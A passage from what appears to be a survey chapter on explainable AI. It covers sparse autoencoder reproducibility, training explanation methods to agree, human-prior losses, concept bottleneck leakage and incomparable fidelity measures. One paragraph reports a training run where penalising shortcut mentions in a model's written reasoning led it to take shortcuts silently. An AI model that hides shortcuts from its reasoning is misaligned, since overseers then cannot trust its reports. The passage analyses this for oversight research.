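| Make training prefer x₁ | Opposite orders | The preference comes from the designer, not the data |
| Delete x₂ | Opposite orders | The model changes and may lose information if x₂ is not an exact copy |

Conditional draws also avoid the impossibility when two features are exact copies, because they always give both features the same credit. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility extends to conditional attributions when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric roles. But their argument starts from a model in which the two features get different conditional credit. No such model exists for exact copies, so the argument can apply only when the correlation is imperfect.

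### Autoencoders that differ only in their random start

An explanation sometimes changes without the model being retrained. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as sums of a few features from a learned dictionary, is itself trained from a random start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed.

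Features have no natural order, so the researchers paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other. An algorithm found the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the directions that detect features and once for the directions that rebuild the activation. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

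Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear meanings. For example, one activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another autoencoder activated on characters inside longer words. The features from a single run therefore can't cover everything the network represents.

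Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used 96 seeds to estimate how often each feature comes back. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results for one layer of GPT-2 depended on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity:

| Type of autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
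|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Keep the 64 strongest features | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Of these three types, the ones that reconstructed better had less reproducible features. More training reduced the last type's share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

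Individual unstable features rarely came back, but together they spanned nearly the same directions in every run, so they were not pure noise. This suggests that each run divided roughly the same space into different features. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. They caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

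Testing for reproducibility also revealed a failure that other checks had missed. Autoencoders trained on a network with random weights can produce features with convincing descriptions, but few of those features reappeared after retraining with a new seed.

### Attempts to make the features reproducible

Gerasimov and colleagues summarise several remedies that researchers tried in 2025. Some tied features to typical examples in the data, or trained on text the model had generated. Others combined several autoencoders, assigned features to groups with set activation rates, or ordered the features so that the first few must reconstruct the activation by themselves.

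Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the features most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable features. The procedure requires several full training runs, so it doesn't show that a better loss could achieve the same result in a single run. Some features drifted towards less reproducible directions during the further training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

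Training on more data can also make features more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with much less data, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the features will recur. In one loosely matched pair, the small-data feature responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

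Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs shared a random start. If they did, independent runs could overlap by less than 29%.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two runs given more and more data must eventually learn the same features. Both runs need the same objective, enough data for the measured loss to approach the true one, and an optimiser that finds the minimum. The hardest condition to meet is that all the best solutions contain the same features. The 20 features in a plane suggest how this can fail, since several sets of directions may describe the plane equally well, and more data would not make any of them a better solution.

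### Fixing the concepts before training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid the matching problem by choosing the features in advance. They used a language model to tag 44 million passages of text, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled the training text with them. Their model, Steerling-8B, then computes its score for each possible output token as

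score = Σ φ_c + ρ,

where φ_c is the contribution of concept c and ρ is the part that no concept explains. The training loss is the usual prediction loss plus weighted penalties, which align the concepts with their labels and keep ρ from taking over the prediction.

The researchers also fix the absence baseline by hiding random tokens behind a mask during training, so the model learns that the mask means "no information here". Every training run therefore uses the same concepts, baseline and additive formula, although the parameters differ. The loss in performance was moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

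With a fixed library, concept 512 has the same intended meaning in every run, but its contribution can differ. Suppose the labels "cancer" and "oncology" always occur together and jointly add 2 to a score. One run could assign 2 to "cancer" and 0 to "oncology", and another could do the reverse. Both would match the labels and make the same prediction, like the models with two thermometers. Madsen and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept can carry information its label doesn't cover, so even its meaning could differ somewhat between runs.

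### Training a model so that methods agree

Different methods often rank the features of one prediction differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Users then have little basis for choosing between the explanations. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, propose to train the model so that the choice matters less. Their loss, as printed, is

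(1 − λ) × classification loss + λ × [μs + (1 − μ)p].

Here p is the Pearson correlation between two methods' attributions for the same input, and s is the Spearman correlation, which compares only how the methods rank the features. λ sets the weight on agreement, and μ splits that weight between the two correlations. Both correlations are useful because they can differ. For example, the attributions (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) have a Pearson correlation above 0.999 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.5, because they disagree about which feature is most important.

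The printed formula has the wrong sign. Correlations rise with agreement, so minimising their sum would make the methods agree less. Agreement increased in the experiments, so the version used there presumably subtracts the correlations.

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small networks on three tabular data sets, with plain gradients and Integrated Gradients as the two methods in the loss. On California house prices with λ = 0.5, the share of feature pairs that these methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods that were not in the loss, such as from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME. On an electricity-price data set, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy and still beat a linear model.

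The training made the networks closer to linear, which is plausible because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. But linearity can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights made networks similarly linear while barely improving agreement.

### When every method agrees on the wrong answer

To check whether training for agreement had broken the explanations, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that could not help with prediction and counted how often one appeared among the five features ranked most important. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% without the agreement term to 9.1% with it. For SmoothGrad on bank-marketing data, it fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. The methods therefore did not reach agreement by favouring the random features, but they could still have agreed on the wrong order of the useful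 ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that no ground truth exists for that order, and they did not test whether people make better judgements with the new explanations.

Several methods can share an error, for example when explaining the function f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.1x₂ at (3, 3). Near this input, changing x₁ has no effect, so plain gradients, SmoothGrad with little noise and a linear fit to nearby points all rank x₂ first. But setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by only 0.3. For a user who wants to know what would happen without each feature, all three methods give the wrong order. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the right order, with attributions of 1 and 0.3, but a majority vote among the four methods would still rank x₂ first.

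Agreement between methods also does not make explanations more reproducible after retraining. With a baseline of zero, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients both give (1, 0) for the first thermometer model and (0, 1) for the second. Either model would fully satisfy the agreement term, so retraining could still switch the explanation from one to the other.

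## Agreement with human reasons

Several explanation methods can agree and all be wrong, so some researchers judge explanations against the reasons a person would give. They have also built loss functions that reward a model or an explainer for agreeing with people. Whether such a loss helps depends on what the optimiser can change to reach agreement.

### Plausible explanations of a bad model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse fidelity with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need an explanation.

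Suppose x₁ is a sign of disease on a scan, and x₂ is a sticker that technicians at one hospital put on the scans of sick patients. The two always occur together in the training data, so a model that returns x₂ predicts perfectly there. A separate program writes the explanations, and its loss is the squared distance from the doctors' attribution, which is (1, 0) for a sick patient. The program reaches zero loss by printing (1, 0), even though the model uses only the sticker. The model will miss every case at a hospital without stickers, and users could not have learned of this flaw from the explanations.

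Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. They suggest this may be the worst case, because the judge believes the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. An unfaithful explanation can also improve users' decisions. In another example, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system, although its highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

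Plausibility and fidelity can still occur together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them across language models, with GPT-4o judging plausibility. The sample was small, and larger models tended to write better explanations in general, so the correlation doesn't show that training for plausibility would improve fidelity.

### Penalising gradients on marked features

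A loss can also act on the model itself. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark features that should not matter and penalise the model's gradient on them. For each training input, they add

λ₁ Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

to the usual prediction error and a small penalty on the network's weights. Aᵢ is 1 if a person marked feature i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. They chose not to reward large gradients on relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large those should be.

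A test of the method added a grey square to a corner of every image of a handwritten digit. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25 × the digit, so it revealed the digit. In the test images, the shades were random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. With the penalty on the squares, it reached about 96% in the test, the same as on normal digits.

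The penalty can be zero even if the model uses the square. Ten digits produce only ten shades, so a network's output could be constant near each shade and change sharply between them. Its gradient on the square would then be zero in every training image, even though the network used the shade to identify the digit. The recovered test accuracy is good evidence that training did not end in such a solution, but only because the squares were changed in the test set.

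Choosing λ₁ by accuracy on validation data, the usual method, fails if those data contain the same misleading squares, because accuracy is then highest when λ₁ is zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction error have similar magnitudes.

Another experiment shows that the marks can change which rule a network learns. Either of two rules was enough to classify a set of small coloured images. One concerned the four corner pixels, and the other concerned three pixels in the top row. Networks always learned the corner rule, but when the researchers penalised gradients on the corners, the network switched to the top-row rule. Marking 50 images was enough if every training batch included some of them.

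If nobody knows which features are misleading, the procedure can penalise the features the last model relied on most and train a new model. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition restored normal accuracy. A person still has to decide which of the resulting models relies on the right features.

### Ranking image regions as people do

Models that answer questions about pictures often don't use the picture. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" from the question alone, even when the bananas are green. The VQA-CP data set reveals this problem because its answers are distributed differently in the test set than in the training set.

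Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps of human attention to correct it. People had seen blurred pictures and sharpened regions until they could answer, which produced maps for about 6% of the questions. HINT computes the network's importance αᵣ for each region r by adding up the slopes of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features. It then minimises

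Σ |αᵣ′ − αᵣ| + λ × prediction loss,

where the sum covers the pairs of regions that the network and the people rank in opposite orders. If people rank the bananas above the market stall but the network's importances are 0.2 and 0.5, the pair adds 0.3. Here λ weights the prediction loss, so a higher λ means less pressure to agree with people. That term is indispensable, because a network that ignored the whole picture would have equal importances everywhere and a ranking loss of zero.

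Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.49% to 46.73%. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights, which determine how much of each region goes into later layers, but accuracy was then 39.37%. Earlier work had shown that such training makes attention maps look more human, but later layers can compute the answer from the question without using the regions. The attention map is then a plausible explanation that hides the model's reliance on a spurious cue. When the researchers covered regions and measured the change in output, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 for the gradients.

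The gain from HINT seemed to show that the network now used the right regions. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with deliberately wrong maps:

| Regions that the loss favoured | Training accuracy | Test accuracy on VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Regions people used | 73.9% | 48.2% |
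| Regions people did not use | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% |

The human maps were no better than random ones, and the differences between the variants were not statistically significant. All the variants lowered training accuracy, which suggests that they worked by making the network rely less on which answers were common in training. A crude penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the data did just as well, with 48.9% accuracy.

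HINT moved the network's importances somewhat towards the human maps, but the network's most important region was one of people's top three for only 29.76% of its correct answers. The ranking loss thus had some of its intended effect, but the control using random maps showed that this effect doesn't explain the higher accuracy.

### Concepts with human labels

A concept bottleneck model makes human reasons part of the computation. One network, g, predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and a second, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained both together by minimising

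L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where y is the correct answer and cⱼ is the human label for concept j. They also tried sequential training, in which g learns the concepts first and f then learns from g's predictions, and independent training, in which f learns from the human labels.

| Training | Knee X-rays, error in severity grade | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
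| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, and it lowered accuracy on the birds by a few percentage points. It also lets a user correct a concept and see the answer change. Replacing just two concepts with a radiologist's labels cut the error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when λ was too small, corrections made the predictions slightly worse, because the concept scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

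The concepts also helped against a spurious cue. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint model misclassified 48.2%. Each concept occurs in many species, and so on many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting the concept.

### How concept scores leak the answer

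Selectors can encode an answer in their choice of features, and a concept model can encode it in the exact values of its scores. Suppose a concept is absent from every image, and the answer is "yes" for half of them. If a network gives the concept a probability of 0.01 for every image, the scores don't distinguish the answers, and the log loss on the answers is 0.693. If it gives 0.02 to the "yes" images instead, every image still counts as "absent" and the average concept loss rises by only 0.005, but a flexible enough f can now predict every answer. In joint training, λ would have to exceed about 137 for this code to increase the total loss, and scores of 0.0100 and 0.0101 would raise the concept loss even less. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds.

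Leakage can occur even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained neither digit. A second network then had to tell from the first network's concept scores whether a digit was odd or even. The concept labels were useless for this, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A score reflects how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, and that distance contains information about the image's other properties.

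The danger for users arises when they correct a concept score. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so training may encode that information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly overwrite it.

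Parisini and colleagues measure leakage as the share of uncertainty about the answer that a predicted concept removes, minus the share that its true label removes. If the predicted concept removes 15% and the true label 10%, the leakage is 0.05. Their measures predicted well how models responded to corrections. But a low value doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design predicted the answer directly from the image and therefore scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck.

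Other tests measure leakage across all the concepts together. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true labels and another on the predicted scores, and counts any better performance by the second as leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models on shuffled concept labels, which carry no information about the image or the answer. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a model that works without human concept labels leaked strongly.

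### Repairs and their price

Mahinpei and colleagues found that two obvious fixes are not enough. When they added unlabelled scores to hold the information that the concepts omit, that information still spread across all the scores, including the labelled ones. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

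A stricter repair rounds every concept to yes or no before f receives it. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three models with such hard concepts and three with soft ones on three image data sets. The hard models leaked almost nothing, but their accuracy depended on how much the concepts covered:

| Data set | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
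| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier that received the true concept labels reached only about 12% accuracy. The soft models scored 60 percentage points higher, so the difference must come from information that the labels don't contain. Their concept accuracy was 98% to 99%, so the usual check of concept accuracy would not have detected this extra information.

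Hard concepts also don't ensure that a model recognises a concept by the right evidence. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of each concept's attribution fell on the body part it names. With one common attribution method, the share was 26% to 40% for birds and 6% to 7% for Pascal-Part, and hard models did not do consistently better than soft ones. The parts in Pascal-Part are small, which lowers the share. Another attribution method gave 53% to 68% for birds. A separate test, which did not use attributions, changed one feature of a bird, such as its wing colour. The models detected the new feature only 28% to 34% of the time, apparently because they had memorised which concepts go with which species.

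Training f on the human labels also prevents f from learning a code, but *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that f then has to work with noisy predictions it never saw in training.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage rather than eliminate it, because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. Its proposed loss penalises errors in the model's answer when the true labels replace the concept scores and the rest of the representation stays the same. This trains the model to respond correctly to these corrections and to keep additional information where they don't destroy it.

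On bird images with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.31% accuracy with this loss, compared with 47.61% for a leak-free model. It also benefited more from corrections. Of the five inputs that mattered most for each species, the two models shared 4.31 on average, nearly as many as two training runs of the leak-free model (4.45). Without this loss, the overlap with the leak-free model was 2.01.

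This repair would help the doctor with the biopsy model, because correcting the tumour grade would no longer erase what the model had inferred about the cancer's spread. However, the doctor still couldn't see that inference. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model explains its answers just as incompletely and is much less accurate. That is a good reason to accept leakage when identifying birds, but a weaker one when someone has to justify each decision, since the leak-free model at least guarantees that nothing outside the listed concepts influenced the answer.

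### Penalising what a model writes

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read this text as an explanation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its text would have seen only a great improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

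The penalty of Ross and colleagues differs because it acts on the gradient, which is computed from the model by a fixed formula. The optimiser can lower that gradient only by changing how the output responds to the marked feature, at least close to the training inputs. Written reasoning is itself an output, so the optimiser can remove a sentence about a shortcut while the model keeps using the shortcut. Attention weights are an intermediate case, since the model computes with them but later layers can make them irrelevant. To find out whether training has changed the model's use of a cue or only the explanation, one can alter the cue and see whether the answer changes, as with the random grey squares.

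### When human reasons help

The case for human priors is strongest when people know that a cue is misleading but the data cannot reveal it. Ross and colleagues cite a model of pneumonia patients that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of readmission. The pattern was real because patients with asthma had received better care, but asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. More data from the same hospitals would have reinforced the error, while a doctor could spot it at once. A gradient penalty would only push asthma's effect on the prediction towards zero, which still understates the danger.

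Priors can also reduce the need for training data. On the small coloured images, a network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy, but fewer than 100 when the loss penalised every pixel except the corners.

Losses that reward agreement with human reasons are hardest to justify when the explanation is supposed to reveal something people don't know. A model may have found a real pattern that no expert would mark as relevant, and a penalty would remove it. It may also have learned a bad rule that nobody anticipated, and an explainer trained to give acceptable reasons would hide it. Auditors should therefore use explainers that haven't been trained to give acceptable reasons.

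Experts can also contribute their knowledge without putting it into a loss. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays a model's decision rules beside three sets of attributions, so that experts can look for contradictions and compare them with what they know. Three specialists who tried it on weather data found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, but the one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions.

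## Why scores from different methods cannot be compared directly

A linear surrogate can have an R² of 0.9, a sparse autoencoder can explain 90% of the variance in a network's activations, and a concept model can recognise 90% of its concepts. These figures don't show which method explains its model best, or that all three do equally well. The argument runs as follows:

1. A score depends on the claim that a tester reads into the explanation, the comparisons that test this claim, and the rule that combines the results into one number.
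2. Explanation methods, each with its customary score, differ in all three.
3. Equal scores therefore need not mean equal quality.

Explanation scores from different methods would be comparable if a formula converted one score into the other and preserved their order. Such a formula links Celsius and Fahrenheit. A reading of 50 means a different temperature on each scale, but the warmer of two rooms always has the higher reading on both. No such formula can exist if two scores rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

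### A reversal within one measure

Infidelity, the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual fall in output, can reverse a ranking by itself. For the product function at (1, 1), where every removal lowers the output by 1, the scores are:

| Attribution | Predicted fall, one feature removed | Infidelity | Predicted fall, both removed | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
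| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

Only the removals change, while the model, the claim and the averaging rule stay the same. One difference is enough for the argument, so Premise 2 is stronger than necessary.

A tester could also mix single and joint removals. If a share p of them remove both features, infidelity is p for (1, 1) and (1 − p)/4 for (1/2, 1/2), so the ranking flips at p = 1/5, where both score 0.2. The attribution (1, 1) gives the correct effect of removing either feature alone but is off by 1 for removing both, while (1/2, 1/2) gives the correct effect of removing both but is off by 1/2 for removing either alone. Someone who can change only one feature at a time should therefore choose (1, 1) despite the equal scores.

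### What each family matches

Across families, even the object that the explanation has to match is different:

| Family | Object matched | Loss | Units of the matching term | Properties imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs with features switched off | Weighted squared error, at most K features | Output squared | Fidelity, sparsity |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs with features missing | Weighted squared error, exact sum | Output squared | Local accuracy, missingness, consistency, symmetry |
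| SmoothGrad | Slopes at noisy inputs | Squared distance between slopes | Output per unit of feature, squared | Fidelity to slopes, stability |
| Self-explaining networks | Correct labels and the network's own slopes | Classification error + λ × gap between slopes | Output per unit of input | Local accuracy, stability |
| Word selectors | Correct labels | Prediction error + λ × number of words | Rating squared | Sufficiency, sparsity |
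| Concept bottlenecks | Correct answers and human concept labels | Answer error + λ × concept error | Log-probability, for yes/no concepts | Plausibility |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations at one layer | Squared reconstruction error + λ × total strength | Activation squared | Fidelity to activations, sparsity |
| Parameter decomposition | The network's weights | Squared difference + penalties for many or complicated parts | Weight squared | Exact sum of weights, sparsity |

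Changing the units can change a score. If a model predicts house prices in thousands of euros instead of euros, LIME's squared error falls by a factor of a million. SmoothGrad's loss also changes if a feature is measured in centimetres instead of metres. Dividing by the total variation, as R² does, removes the units but makes the score depend on how much variation there was to explain. An R² of 0.9 for outputs can't be compared directly with 90% of the variance explained in activations, because the first measures improvement over guessing the mean output and the second measures improvement over guessing the mean activation.

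### Eight methods with two settings

Within the attribution methods, the differences are smaller than their names suggest. Han and colleagues describe eight of them as one procedure, which fits a linear surrogate to the model in some neighbourhood of the input by minimising some loss. The last column applies each method to the product function at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero and a kernel width of 1 for LIME:

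| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Squared error in outputs | (1, 1) |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | (1, 1) |
| Plain gradients | Input plus noise that shrinks to zero | Gradient matching | (1, 1) |
| Gradient × Input | Input times a number close to 1 | Gradient matching | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | Input times a number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | (1/2, 1/2) |
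| LIME | Random features off, exponential kernel | Squared error in outputs | (0.73, 0.73) |
| KernelSHAP | Random features off, Shapley kernel | Squared error in outputs | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Squared error in outputs | (1, 1) |

Han and colleagues tested the theory by explaining 100 predictions of a network that estimates countries' life expectancy. They ran seven of the methods in standard software, then minimised the corresponding losses directly. The two sets of explanations were very similar.

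Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns models that no surrogate of the chosen kind can match everywhere. Let d be the largest error that even the best surrogate makes at any input. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d. For the product function, a linear surrogate's errors at the four on/off inputs always satisfy

e(0, 0) − e(1, 0) − e(0, 1) + e(1, 1) = 1,

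so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. The equally weighted fit reaches this minimum, while the surrogate x₁ + x₂ − 1 has its whole error at (0, 0).

The theorem is close to a restatement of its assumption, because a surrogate that can't match the model everywhere must differ from it somewhere. It doesn't show that all methods are equally good on average, or that the bad neighbourhood matters to anyone. If users never meet an input with both features absent, the error at (0, 0) doesn't affect them.

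In experiments, Han and colleagues changed the features that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how far the output moved. If the ranking is good, the output should move very little. When they replaced these features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Each method did well on the kind of change that its own loss contains, so a test can favor some methods even when every method takes the same test.

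### Three choices behind every fidelity measure

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega work out premise 1 in detail. They write a fidelity measure as

score = A[ℓ(ω)], with comparisons ω drawn from ν.

Here ν determines which changed inputs the tester tries, ℓ gives each comparison a mark based on the model's outputs for the original and changed inputs, and A combines the marks. For infidelity, ν is the distribution of removals, ℓ is minus the squared gap between the fall in the model's output and the sum of the removed attributions, and A is the average. Faithfulness correlation, another common measure, records both quantities for each removal, and A is the correlation between them. Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged, so this measure can't distinguish the attributions (1, 1) from (1/2, 1/2),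 although infidelity can.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some test whether attributions predict changes in output. Others test whether disturbing the top features changes the output, or whether those features are enough to preserve it. The form covers only measures that query a fixed model at changed inputs, so it excludes tests that retrain the model and would need an extension for losses on activations or weights.

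They then prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse each other's rankings. Their model has four on/off features and returns 20 when all are on. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the top two features of each attribution:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
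|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its sufficiency is the worst of the three because features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. Switching on a feature never lowers the model's output, so the model isn't especially strange.

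Reversals also happen in trained networks, although a constructed example can't show how often. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 methods on a network that classifies retinal scans. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through the network, came first on one measure, monotonicity correlation (0.944), and last on another, faithfulness estimate (0.012).

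Shanklin and colleagues argue that disagreements like this arise because the shared idea of faithfulness is incomplete, rather than because people hold rival ideas of it or because the measures are imperfect instruments for the same quantity. Everyone agrees that an explanation's claim about the model should be true, but a list of numbers leaves that claim unspecified. If they are right, better instruments won't end the disagreement, and testers have to choose the measure that fits the explanation's use.

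### Two reasons for refusing a loan

Their test case is a US legal requirement that lenders who refuse credit tell the applicant the "principal reasons". These must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting these reasons. It groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

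Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure selects the reasons that score highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. That measure compares how much the risk falls when random groups of factors are set to their reference values with the share of the stated reasons in each group. The procedure therefore uses a fidelity measure implicitly, and the bank's choices need the same justification as any other measure.

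A reference profile close to the approval threshold suits this setting, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it should show where the application fell short. An official example also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

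Joint effects are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score (in log-odds), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points evenly between credit history and credit use, so a notice that lists the two largest values names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the credit-use figure is a mistake in the applicant's file, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

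The same numbers support a third notice if the applicant can correct two factors:

| Question | Reasons named | Fall in risk score if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors have the largest Shapley shares? | Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Which single corrections help most? | Short history, high credit use | 4 |
| Which two corrections help most together? | Late payments, and either short history or high credit use | 7 |

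Shanklin and colleagues find that the law doesn't determine how joint effects should count. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail, because it gives no credit to two factors that are each enough to trigger the same penalty.

### Whether the methods share an idea of explanation

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, defend a stronger thesis. They sort methods by what their inventors assumed about the existence of explanations and about people's ability to know them:

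| Group | Assumption | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | The explanation exists, and analysing the model reveals it completely | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad |
| Contemporary realist | It exists, but people can study it only from some viewpoint | LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM |
| Interpretive | It exists only in human minds | LRP, HINT, concept bottlenecks |
| Postmodern | It exists only in relation to something else, such as a reference input | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |

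They connect this to incommensurability, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for when scientific schools lack a common standard because they start from different assumptions. Comparing methods from different groups may therefore be difficult or even meaningless, because a test that suits one group assumes something another group rejects.

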